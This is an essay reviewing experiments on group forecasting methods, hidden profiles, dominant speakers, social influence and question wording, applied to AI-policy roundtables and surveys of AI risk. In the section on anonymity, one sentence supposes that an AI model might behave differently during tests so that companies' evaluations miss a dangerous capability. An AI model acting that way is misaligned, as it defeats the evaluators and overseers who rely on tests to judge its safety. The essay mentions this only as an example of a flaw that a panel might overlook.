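Before running their experiment, Graefe and Armstrong had argued in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2007) that Delphi could replace most face-to-face meetings, except those for negotiating or selling. They also asked eight specialists to predict the experiment's results, and none expected meetings to do better than any of the structured methods.

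The researchers randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, eleven for each of four methods. Nearly all the groups had four to six members. Each group had an hour to estimate ten percentages, such as the share of the US population aged 65 or over in 2000, given that the share in 1900 was 4.1%. Participants received $10 for coming, and the more accurate groups or individuals earned a bonus.

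Groups in ordinary meetings sat around a table and agreed on an answer to each question. Members of nominal groups answered privately, discussed the questions and answered privately again, and the median of the second answers became the group's estimate. Delphi groups followed the same steps through software, but shared their reasons in written comments instead of conversation. The fourth method was a prediction market, in which participants trade contracts whose final value depends on the true answer. Participants buy when they think the price is too low and sell when they think it is too high, and the last price is the group's estimate.

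| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Improvement on individuals' first estimates | Improvement on the average of the group's first estimates | Questions significantly better than meetings | Questions significantly worse than meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 3.60 | 0.54 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 3.10 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 3.05 | 0.17 | 0 | 3 |
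| Ordinary meetings | 7.21 | not measured | not measured | | |

The methods ranked roughly as the researchers expected, but the overall differences were not statistically significant. Delphi's average error was 22% smaller than the meetings', but that lead came entirely from the questions about overweight children and households with a computer. Across the other eight questions, its average error was larger. Delphi was significantly more accurate than the meetings on the shares of older people and of overweight children. It was less accurate on five of the ten questions, though never significantly.

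Delphi answers were 3.60 points closer to the truth than the participants' first estimates, but averaging each group's first estimates would have achieved about 3.06 points of that improvement. A body with little time may therefore get most of the benefit on questions like these by asking everyone for a private estimate and averaging the answers.

Participants preferred the methods that let them talk to each other. Nominal groups received the best ratings on seven of eight measures, including cooperation and satisfaction, and ordinary meetings came second on six. Prediction markets received the worst ratings, partly because participants found them hard to use. However, people in ordinary meetings were the least confident in their group's answers, and people in Delphi groups were the most confident. These ratings matter because officials and stakeholders may ignore the result of a process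 they dislike. Nominal groups were rated better than ordinary meetings, so a policy body can add private estimates to a discussion without making participants less satisfied.

This experiment is evidence against the claim that structured methods always beat meetings by a wide margin. Graefe and Armstrong expected the meetings to lose, and their Delphi was better than most laboratory versions because it passed on participants' comments. But with only eleven groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage, so it doesn't show that the methods are equally good. The setting favored meetings in that the students had no bosses in the room to defer to, and Graefe and Armstrong would expect meetings to do worse in a real hierarchy. The general-knowledge questions put meetings at a disadvantage, because nobody had special information to share, which is the main thing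 a meeting could add.

### Hidden profiles

A roundtable on AI in hospitals might include an engineer who knows how often a diagnostic system fails, a nurse who knows that night staff ignore its alerts, and an insurer who knows what past errors cost. Together they could reach a conclusion that none of them could reach alone.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups combine such facts. Students read descriptions of three candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. In 18 groups, every member read the full descriptions, and 83% of these groups chose A.

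The other 38 groups received the same information, divided among the members. In one version, each member read only two of A's eight good points and all four of its bad ones, but all four of B's good points and only one of its bad ones. B therefore looked better than A to every member, although the four members together had the complete descriptions. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by combining what they know. Only 18% of these groups chose A, fewer than if they had picked at random.

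Although the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might hold different information, discussion made matters slightly worse. In the version just described, support for B rose from 61% of students before discussion to 75% afterwards, and support for A fell from 25% to 20%. Across the whole experiment, 52 of the 56 groups chose a candidate who had started with at least as much support as any rival.

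Stasser and Titus attribute the failure to two biases in what people mention. People tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. Facts that many members know also have more chances of coming up, so the group spends its time on what everyone knew before arriving. Suppose that each of twenty people at a roundtable has a 10% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to all twenty will come up about 88% of the time, and a fact known to one person only 10% of the time.

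Other researchers have repeated this experiment many times. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, summarise a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012). Groups that brought out more of their members' unique information tended to make better decisions (a correlation of 0.56, or about 31% of the variation in decision quality). The share of discussion spent on unique information was more weakly correlated with decision quality (0.25, or about 6% of the variation). Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, report that the same meta-analysis found groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members had full information.

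More talk doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better. But according to a summary in The Psychologist, groups that talked more tended to share less of the information that only some members had. In the experiment by Sharika and colleagues, groups that chose correctly talked for about as long as groups that didn't.

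### Why pooling fails, and what helps

Groups can choose badly even when members share every fact. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave each participant partial information, then a transcript of a discussion in which members had shared all the information. Participants hardly ever found the best option, because they judged the new facts in light of what they already preferred. A chair who makes sure that everyone speaks would not remove this bias.

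Groups can also choose badly because members misremember the evidence. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid participants for choosing the best candidate and told them what each characteristic was worth, so nobody could disagree about values. Groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Members often misremembered what they had read. Others could correct a mistake about a shared fact, but not one about a fact that only one person had seen. Submitting written evidence before a meeting would avoid some of these errors.

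Groups do much better when members share facts before stating preferences. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which some groups exchanged facts before stating their preferences, while others stated their preferences first. Of the groups that began with facts, 40% solved the hidden profile, compared with 7% of the others. Roundtables often begin with each participant stating a position, the order that worked less well in this experiment.

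This result is also a problem for structured protocols, because Delphi and IDEA both show participants one another's first estimates before the panel has shared all its facts. The effect may be smaller for numerical estimates, since these experiments asked people to choose among options, but an organiser could reduce the risk by circulating evidence and reasons before the estimates.

Groups also did better when members knew who had expertise on what, and when they had to rank every option instead of choosing one. Making groups answerable to an outside audience did not help. In a hiring task, Nicholson and colleagues asked groups to imagine that their decision had already failed and to explain why, which improved the exchange of information and the quality of decisions.

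### Newer comparisons

More recent experiments have found conditions in which discussion works well. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes a study that Joaquin Navajas and colleagues ran with the audience at a live event. People answered estimation questions privately, then briefly discussed them in groups of five and agreed on answers. The final analysis covered 280 groups, or 1,400 people. Averaging the answers of four groups (twenty people) gave better estimates than averaging the private answers of all 1,400.

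Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes a follow-up in which some groups were told to split each question into smaller parts and estimate those. Their errors were lower by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. People who split up the questions working alone gained less, which suggests that the groups improved the reasoning and didn't merely average it.

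Mercier and Claidière note in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* that discussion tends to reduce the independence that averaging relies on. Several small groups that don't meet one another limit this loss, because people can reason together while the groups' errors stay largely separate. For a body with thirty invited experts, this is a reason to average the answers of six groups of five instead of holding one large meeting.

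Discussion also helps when one member can demonstrate the right answer to the rest. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues used the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Across six studies, most people expected group discussion to help less than it did. Few questions about AI risk have answers that anyone can prove during a meeting, so discussion may help less with them.

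*Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2020) compared discussion groups with prediction markets on hidden-profile tasks. The groups outperformed the markets when participants had no conflicts of interest, but did worse than the markets when participants had conflicts. Participants trusted groups more than markets in both cases. At a roundtable, a company may withhold an unfavourable test result to protect its product, and a friendly discussion gives the other participants no way to notice.

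*Zooming in and Zoning out* (Javalagi, Harris-Watson and DeChurch, 2023) compared classroom teams working on hidden profiles before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that discussing over Zoom led to worse decisions. The pandemic forced the change of format, so other differences between the periods may have contributed.

### From classrooms to policy panels

Most participants in these experiments were students in groups of three to seven, with no seniority to defer to or reputation to protect. An AI roundtable may have thirty participants, some of whom fund or regulate the others. Graefe and Armstrong expect such pressures to hurt meetings, while Rowe and Wright think that real experts' knowledge of one another might help them. These experiments cannot show how such relationships affect meetings, but field tests with practising experts, such as those of the IDEA protocol, provide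 part of the answer.

The questions were also easier to score than those that policymakers ask. Graefe and Armstrong cite earlier evidence that findings about calibration on general-knowledge questions don't carry over to forecasting. Their own experiment measured how far single-number estimates were from the truth, and the hidden-profile experiments measured how often groups chose the best option. A group can do well on either measure and still give badly calibrated probabilities. Green and colleagues warn that if nobody on a panel knows the subject, both Delphi and a meeting will only make people more confident in their ignorance. Panels on the newest AI systems may lack that knowledge.

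Participants risked losing at most a few dollars or some course credit for a wrong answer. No participant's employer stood to gain from a particular estimate, though Maciejovsky and Budescu created limited conflicts of interest.

Even the unstructured meetings had more structure than most roundtables. In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, the unstructured groups had to write down a number for each of ten precise questions. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups had to pick one option from a short list. Roundtables seldom require either, so they may do worse than the meetings in the experiments.

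## How dominant participants shape group judgements

Another weakness of roundtables is that one participant can sway the whole group by speaking first, talking most, having high status or making disagreement uncomfortable. That person may be the best informed, so the most useful experiments measure accuracy as well as influence.

### Speaking first and talking most

Suppose 31 people say in turn whether they expect a safeguard to hold or fail. Both answers seem equally likely beforehand, and each person has private evidence that points to the right answer two times out of three. If the first two speakers both say "fail", a third person whose evidence points to "hold" should still say "fail", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so the group ends up nearly unanimous based on two people's evidence. If the first two disagree, a later pair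 can start the same process. If everyone reasons this way, and trusts their own evidence in a tie, the group will be wrong about one time in five. If all 31 wrote down their answers before anyone spoke, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

When people hear conclusions without the evidence behind them, they may follow earlier speakers even if they are neither timid nor careless. Economists call this herding. The effect is weaker when speakers give their reasons, because later speakers can then judge the evidence instead of counting opinions.

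Talking time affects how competent a person seems. *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?* (Anderson and Kilduff, 2009) reports two studies. In the first, teams of four students had 45 minutes to design a mock organisation or website, then rated one another. The most dominant members received the highest ratings for general intelligence. Those ratings might have been fair, since the task had no right answer. In the second study, the researchers filmed groups solving maths problems. According to dvm360's *Speak up-or forever fall behind*, observers still picked the most outspoken members as the most competent, even when those members got the problems wrong.

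Management Issues' *survival of the loudest* cites Anderson's finding that people in the top quarter for dominance gave answers 63% of the time and people in the bottom quarter 36% of the time, although the two groups were equally competent. If their answers were equally accurate, the dominant members gave about 1.75 times as many correct answers and as many wrong ones. A listener who noticed only the correct answers would overrate the dominant members. Most claims at an AI roundtable are harder to check than a maths answer, so listeners there are less likely to notice a confident speaker's mistakes.

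### Status and accuracy

Status influences whom people listen to even before discussion of the subject begins. To test whether this influence is justified, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 professionals in fields such as epidemiology, biosecurity and weed ecology. Participants briefly described their training and experience, then privately rated, from 0 to 10, how well each person, including themselves, would answer factual questions about the workshop's subject. They answered five to ten such questions alone, discussed them as a group with a facilitator, and answered again in private.

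Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. Across the six workshops, people's ratings of their own expertise had a correlation of 0.85 with their peers' ratings of them. This held even in workshops where most participants were strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. People with more years of experience received higher ratings in every workshop.

The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. In the final round, the correlations between how highly experts were rated and how accurate they were ranged from −0.12 to 0.47, and none was statistically significant. But the workshops were too small to rule out a real relationship, and in one of them a correlation of 0.44 narrowly missed significance. Combining all six, weighted by size, gives a correlation of about 0.18, so status would account for about 3% of the variation in experts' accuracy. Status may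 be slightly informative, but much less so than the participants thought.

In all but one workshop, the average of the group's final answers was about as accurate as the best-regarded person's answers, or more so. In the exception, the best-regarded person was the second most accurate individual and slightly beat the average. Discussion could also help experienced people. In a workshop on frog biology, several of the most experienced participants improved substantially after discussion, and the correlation between status and accuracy rose from −0.19 to 0.47.

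These results suggest that a group of qualified people gains little by deferring to its most eminent members. They don't show that expertise is worthless, since the organisers had invited only people with relevant training or experience.

### Fear of standing out

In a 1951 experiment, Solomon Asch showed that people will give an obviously wrong answer to a factual question after seeing everyone else disagree with them. In the doctoral thesis *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) separates two motives for going along with a group. Under normative influence, people conform to avoid disapproval and may privately keep their original belief. Under informational influence, they treat other people's answers as evidence and change their minds.

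The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated Asch's experiment in 1955 with some participants who could see one another and others who exchanged answers anonymously. Both groups conformed, but the anonymous group conformed significantly less, so anonymity reduced the pressure without removing the influence of other people's answers.

Normative influence is a particular problem for roundtable summaries because they record what people were willing to say in front of the others. If an official doubts a safeguard but doesn't want to contradict a minister, that official will appear in the summary as part of the consensus. A private estimate after the discussion would reveal the doubt.

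### When people see one another's estimates

Informational influence can be a problem even when nobody feels any pressure. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and estimated six quantities five times each. Between estimates, students saw the group's average for two of the quantities, everyone's estimates for another two, and no information about the others' answers for the last two. They earned money for accurate estimates and gained nothing by agreeing.

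Students who saw other people's estimates moved towards one another, but the groups didn't become significantly more accurate. The true answer also tended to fall nearer the edge of a group's range of estimates, and sometimes outside it. The students still became more confident than students who hadn't seen any estimates. A policymaker who took their agreement and confidence as signs of reliability would have been wrong.

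One question was how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The correct answer was 198. The median first estimate was 170, but a few very high guesses pulled the average up to 838. As with the starfish estimates, the median is the safer figure for an organiser to show the panel.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that social influence undermines group judgement. Becker objects that their experiment was too small to detect a likely improvement in the groups' accuracy, and cites a reanalysis in which Farrell (2011) found that the individual students became more accurate.

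Both findings can be true because the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. If the variance falls and the group's error doesn't change, the members' errors must have fallen too. Suppose the true value is 20 and two experts say 10 and 30. Each is off by 10, but their average is exactly right. If they talk and both settle on 15, each expert is off by only 5, but their average is now off by 5 as well. To find out whether a discussion helped, an organiser therefore has to compare the group's combined estimates from before and after it.

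### Groups with and without a central figure

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported a larger online experiment with 1,360 people. Participants estimated each quantity, such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats, three times. Some were in networks of 40 in which everyone saw the average estimate of four others. Others were in networks of 40 in which one central person saw the average estimate of the other 39, who saw only that person's estimates. The researchers chose the central person at random and did not tell participants how the network worked. A third set of participants revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

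| Condition | Error of the group's average, first estimates | Error of the group's average, third estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Everyone sees four others | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Central person pulls towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Central person pulls away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the networks without a central person, the group's average became more accurate in 12 of 13 trials, although the spread of estimates fell by 43%. Influence helped because the more accurate participants tended to change their estimates less, so the others moved towards them. Rowe and Wright had seen the same pattern in their Delphi experiment.

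In the networks with a central person, accuracy depended on whether that person's estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth. The central person pulled the group away from the truth in 27 of 57 cases, almost half. Choosing a better central person would have been difficult, because participants who were accurate on one kind of question were hardly more likely than others to be accurate on another. Specialists answering questions from their own field may be more consistent.

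Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the accuracy of a crowd's average, but other factors matter too. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) describes the earlier findings as conflicting and relates the effect of influence to how the first estimates are distributed. Still, the experiment by Becker and colleagues is good evidence against a general rule that experts must never see one another's estimates, and it gives organisers a reason to make sure that everyone hears from several people rather than mainly from one.

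### One confident voice among five

In the same experiment, most second estimates fell between the participant's first estimate and the number the participant had seen. On average, these participants gave their own estimate a weight of 0.63 and the other number a weight of 0.37.

Suppose five experts privately estimate the chance of a serious AI incident within a year. Four estimate 10%, 12%, 15% and 18%. The fifth estimates 45%, speaks first in the discussion, sounds certain and doesn't change position. The table shows the result if each of the other four moves 37% of the way to 45%. For comparison, the last row shows the result if nobody dominates and each of the five moves 37% of the way to the average of the other four.

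| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 45 | 20 | 15 |
| After one confident speaker | 23.0 | 24.2 | 26.1 | 28.0 | 45 | 29.3 | 26.1 |
| After an equal exchange | 14.6 | 15.7 | 17.3 | 18.9 | 33.4 | 20 | 17.3 |

The confident expert's estimate now has about half the weight in the group's average, up from a fifth. If the expert repeats the claim and the others move another 26% of the way toward it, the typical second revision in the experiment, the average reaches 33%. The median has also risen by 11 points, so using it instead would not correct the shift. In the equal exchange, everyone is just as open to persuasion, but the average stays at 20%.

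If the true chance is about 15%, the confident expert has made the group's judgement much worse. If it is about 40% and the expert has read unpublished incident reports, the group was right to listen. The final average is the same in both cases, and a reader would need the private estimates to see that one person had moved everyone else.

### The case for letting experts talk

Cooke's classical model usually keeps experts apart, which would be the safest protocol if influence were always harmful. The best evidence for allowing discussion comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. Groups of about ten people used the IDEA protocol, holding remote discussions between their two private estimates, to forecast events such as whether Turkey would release an imprisoned Kurdish leader by a given date. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018), in *Classical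 meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, found that the members' loss of independence was "relatively modest" and that better group accuracy made up for it.

A second analysis, *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, covers 150 participants and 155 questions over four years. It found that most participants had better Brier scores after the discussion. Participants who posted more comments and shared or read more material also had better scores, although keen participants may simply be better forecasters. No control group answered twice without a discussion, so some of the gain could have come from answering a second time. In the network experiment, people who answered three times without seeing anyone else's estimates barely improved as a group, but they had only a minute for each answer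 and couldn't look anything up.

Hanea and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to groups whose members want status or guard information. Many policy roundtables are groups of this kind.

Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017), in *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, studied a workshop on threats to two bays in New Zealand. They interviewed experts on fisheries, aquaculture, recreation and biodiversity one by one, then brought most of them together. There, facilitators showed the combined interview results and pressed the experts to defend their views. Each expert then scored the risks again alone. The researchers expected groupthink to bring the estimates closer together and narrow the ranges.

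Among the 14 experts whose estimates could be compared, the estimates moved closer together but the ranges became wider. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 1 (complete loss), the average distance between an expert's best estimate and the group's average fell by 0.04 to 0.08, depending on the subject, while the ranges widened by 0.09 to 0.16. Some of the agreement came from clearer language. Before the workshop, different experts had named farming, forestry and land clearing as threats, when many of them feared the sediment that all three wash into the sea. Experts also challenged one another's views, and those with more extreme estimates tended to moderate them.

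This evidence is encouraging but weak. The study had no control group, and only two to six experts scored each subject. Nobody knows the true impacts, so the extreme views that some experts gave up may have been right. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the earlier ones were too narrow, which is likely because experts are often overconfident.

The forecasters in the IDEA groups, by contrast, gave narrower ranges after discussion. Hanea and colleagues suspect this was because they saw other people's ranges, since the most active members didn't narrow theirs any more than the rest. The Zurich students also became more confident when they saw only numbers. Together, these results suggest that people become more confident when they see agreement and less confident when they have to defend a view. No one has tested this directly by comparing the two kinds of feedback on the same questions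 with similar experts.

### What anonymity can and cannot fix

Delphi's main defence against dominance is anonymity, which hides status and makes disagreement easier. But Hanea and colleagues point out that when a group also talks, people may decline to defend an estimate because doing so would identify it as theirs. The expert in the example who had read unpublished reports might then not mention them.

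Anonymity does not guarantee equal influence either. In the network experiment, the central participants were strangers to everyone else and nobody knew the network had a centre, yet the central participants' estimates largely determined whether the group became more or less accurate. A Delphi facilitator who circulates only a few panellists' comments puts those panellists in a similar position.

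Anonymous feedback also can't correct an error that most of the panel shares. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that, in laboratory tests of a version of Delphi, groups could easily go wrong on questions that suggest a single compelling but wrong answer. If most members of an AI panel assume that a company's tests would catch any dangerous capability, each round of feedback will show them that the others agree, and the few who doubt it will feel pressure to conform simply because they are outnumbered. Someone who can explain how a model might behave differently during tests would help more than another anonymous round.

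Status and interests can also affect the result before the first questionnaire goes out. Organisers often find panellists by asking for recommendations, and workshops run by Burgman and colleagues suggest that people recommend colleagues for their experience, which is a weak guide to accuracy. An interested party who influences the invitations can steer the result without speaking. If the organiser of the five-person panel replaces the expert who said 10% with a second expert who says 45%, the average of the private estimates rises from 20% to 27%. This is most of the shift that the confident speaker caused, and making every answer anonymous would not reduce it.

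## How the wording of questions changes risk estimates

An organiser can also shift a panel's estimate without replacing anyone, by wording the question differently. The most extreme known example comes from a 2022 tournament on existential risk, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median expert said 6% and the median superforecaster 1%.

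The institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and US, according to a summary that Williams co-wrote. It then went back to the same group and had them fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of giving a percentage. It also showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

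| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public, as a percentage | Public, as 1 in X with examples | Ratio of the public's two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With a world population of about eight billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. A government weighing the cost of a safety rule could reach opposite conclusions depending on which estimate it used, even though the same group of people gave both.

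### Why the two formats disagree

The follow-up changed the scale and added examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the institute's research directors, who suspects that most people can't distinguish between very small probabilities because they rarely encounter one-in-a-million events in daily life. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

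A percentage scale probably inflates estimates of very small risks, because anything below 1% needs a decimal point. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may write 1% without meaning one in a hundred. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Americans about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, although the median was around 15%.

The examples may have distorted answers in the other direction. In later work, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant that the risk was as unlikely as anything on the list, in which case the 1 in 15 million partly reflects which examples the institute picked. Neither figure reliably measures what the public believes or provides much evidence about the true risk.

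An institute employee, commenting on the report in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's own participants. Most of the experts already had considered views on these risks, so the format had less room to influence them, and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities than educated members of the public. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't materially move either side, which suggests that participants held their views firmly.

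Even if the 1-in-X format cut superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction risk by a factor of only 1,000 instead of 600,000, their median would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. By September 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried the format on experts or superforecasters. Track records can't show which group's estimates to trust either, since the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

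### Surveys of AI researchers

Experts do respond to wording when the events are less remote. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading machine learning conferences, starting with the 352 researchers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked some researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation.

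An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the combined forecasts from three surveys:

| Survey year | 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
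| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected machines to manage all tasks moved 13 years earlier, a large change for one year. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changed the date by more than five times as much. In the 2016 survey, the gap between the two wordings was also larger than the gap between respondents from Asia, who expected machines to manage all tasks in 30 years, and respondents from North America, who expected it in 74.

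Some of the difference between the dates may come from ambiguity rather than framing. A respondent could take "every task" to mean things one can specify and check, but think of an occupation as including trust and responsibility too, and so consistently give different answers to two different questions. Either way, a policymaker who sees only one of the dates can't tell how much it depends on whether the question asked about tasks or occupations.

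The surveys also varied whether researchers gave a probability or a date. Under the "fixed years" wording, respondents say how likely machine intelligence is within, for example, 10, 20 or 50 years. Under "fixed probabilities", they say in how many years the chance will reach 10%, 50% or 90%. The two wordings should produce the same forecast, since someone who names 2047 as the year with a 50% chance should also answer 50% when asked how likely it is by 2047. But in the 2023 survey, people who received the fixed-years version gave later forecasts.

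The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used both versions of the question with 289 researchers and combined the answers into a single date, 2060, for a 50% chance. This stops either version from determining the result, but it hides any difference between the estimates they produce. If the estimates differ, the combined date depends partly on how many people received each version.

These effects are much smaller than the one in the public survey. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047. When asked about all occupations, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, which puts their estimate for 2047 between 10% and 50%. The change in wording therefore altered the estimate by less than a factor of five. This gives some support to the view that experts are steadier than the public, but a probability near 50% can't fall by a factor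 of 600,000 without becoming negligible. Repeating the institute's public comparison with AI researchers would settle the matter.

A later study suggests that changing the wording affects comparisons between groups less than it affects the numbers. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public guessed how each group would answer a question about when AI systems will have subjective experience. Some gave a percentage for a fixed date and others gave a year for a fixed probability. When asked for a percentage, researchers guessed 44% on average for other researchers and 53% for the public. When asked for a year, their median guesses were about 2050 for researchers and 2040 for the public. Under both wordings, researchers expected the public to be more ready than other researchers to believe in AI experience, and members of the public expected the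 opposite.

### The dispute over the expert panel's scenarios

Problems can also arise in how a report describes a survey question. In November 2025, the same institute published the first results of a monthly survey of 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario for AI progress, and a 28% chance that it would match a "slow" one.

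Outside readers pointed out that the survey had asked for the percentage of the panel's members who would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not for these probabilities. The two are different, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose two experts are asked what percentage of a panel will choose "rapid". The first thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't, so her best forecast is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 15 = 21.5%. The second thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance but expects a more cautious panel, with 60% choosing "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. His best forecast is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 5 = 21.5%. Their answers are identical even though he thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as she does.

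The institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so nobody could score a direct forecast of it, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Karger added that it is useful to separate what a stubborn expert believes from what that expert thinks the panel will conclude. He also said the critics were overstating the damage, since several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. One critic accepted that a flaw in one of the 18 questions didn't invalidate the rest.

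By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the text to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The description is now accurate, but the correction can't fix answers from participants who misread the question. At least one superforecaster said he had misread it, and nobody knows how many others did.

Separately, a critic argued that the survey's scenarios made fast progress look like the minimum, because respondents had no option slower than the "slow" one. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the survey's authors replied that "best match" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. More scenarios would also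 have made a long survey longer.

The author is right that sceptics had a valid answer available. But they can still infer from the label "slow" what the organisers regard as slow, which could affect how they divide the remaining votes. Part of the complaint is weaker now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI scores on benchmarks, including a test of hard programming problems, rose faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. That makes the software part of the slow scenario look less aggressive, but not the part about dishwashers. The institute could measure the effect of the labels by giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with little progress beyond 2025.

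### How a roundtable frames its subject

Roundtables have no questionnaire, but the title, agenda, background paper and order of speakers affect what participants say, as question wording does in a survey. A meeting called "Preventing AI catastrophes" and one called "Removing barriers to safe AI" could cover the same draft law, but the title influences who comes and which remarks they consider relevant.

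*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of a self-selected audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median attendee put the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%, while the median AI researcher answering a similar question in the 2023 survey said 5%. The study attributes the difference to who chose to attend, differences between the two populations, an added word ("unimpeded"), answer ranges in place of free numbers, and the two years between the surveys. Because all of these changed together, the comparison can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the audience.

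A roundtable's agenda determines which risks get any attention. In polling that Rethink Priorities describes, YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. A risk that isn't on such a list gets no votes, just as a risk that isn't on an agenda usually gets no paragraph in the summary. The time given to each risk also affects the summary. If an agenda gives an hour to bioweapons and ten minutes to job losses, the summary will contain more about bioweapons even if the participants are more worried about jobs.

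Background papers can change how likely a danger seems without adding any evidence about it. Medical Xpress (2022) describes an experiment in which 390 people were told that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group saw a list of the kinds of flea responsible and thought infection more likely. Another group saw the same list with a probability for each kind and thought infection less likely. If the result carries over to AI, a paper that lists six ways a model could help an attacker will raise concern, and the same paper with a small probability beside each will lower it, even if the total risk is the same.

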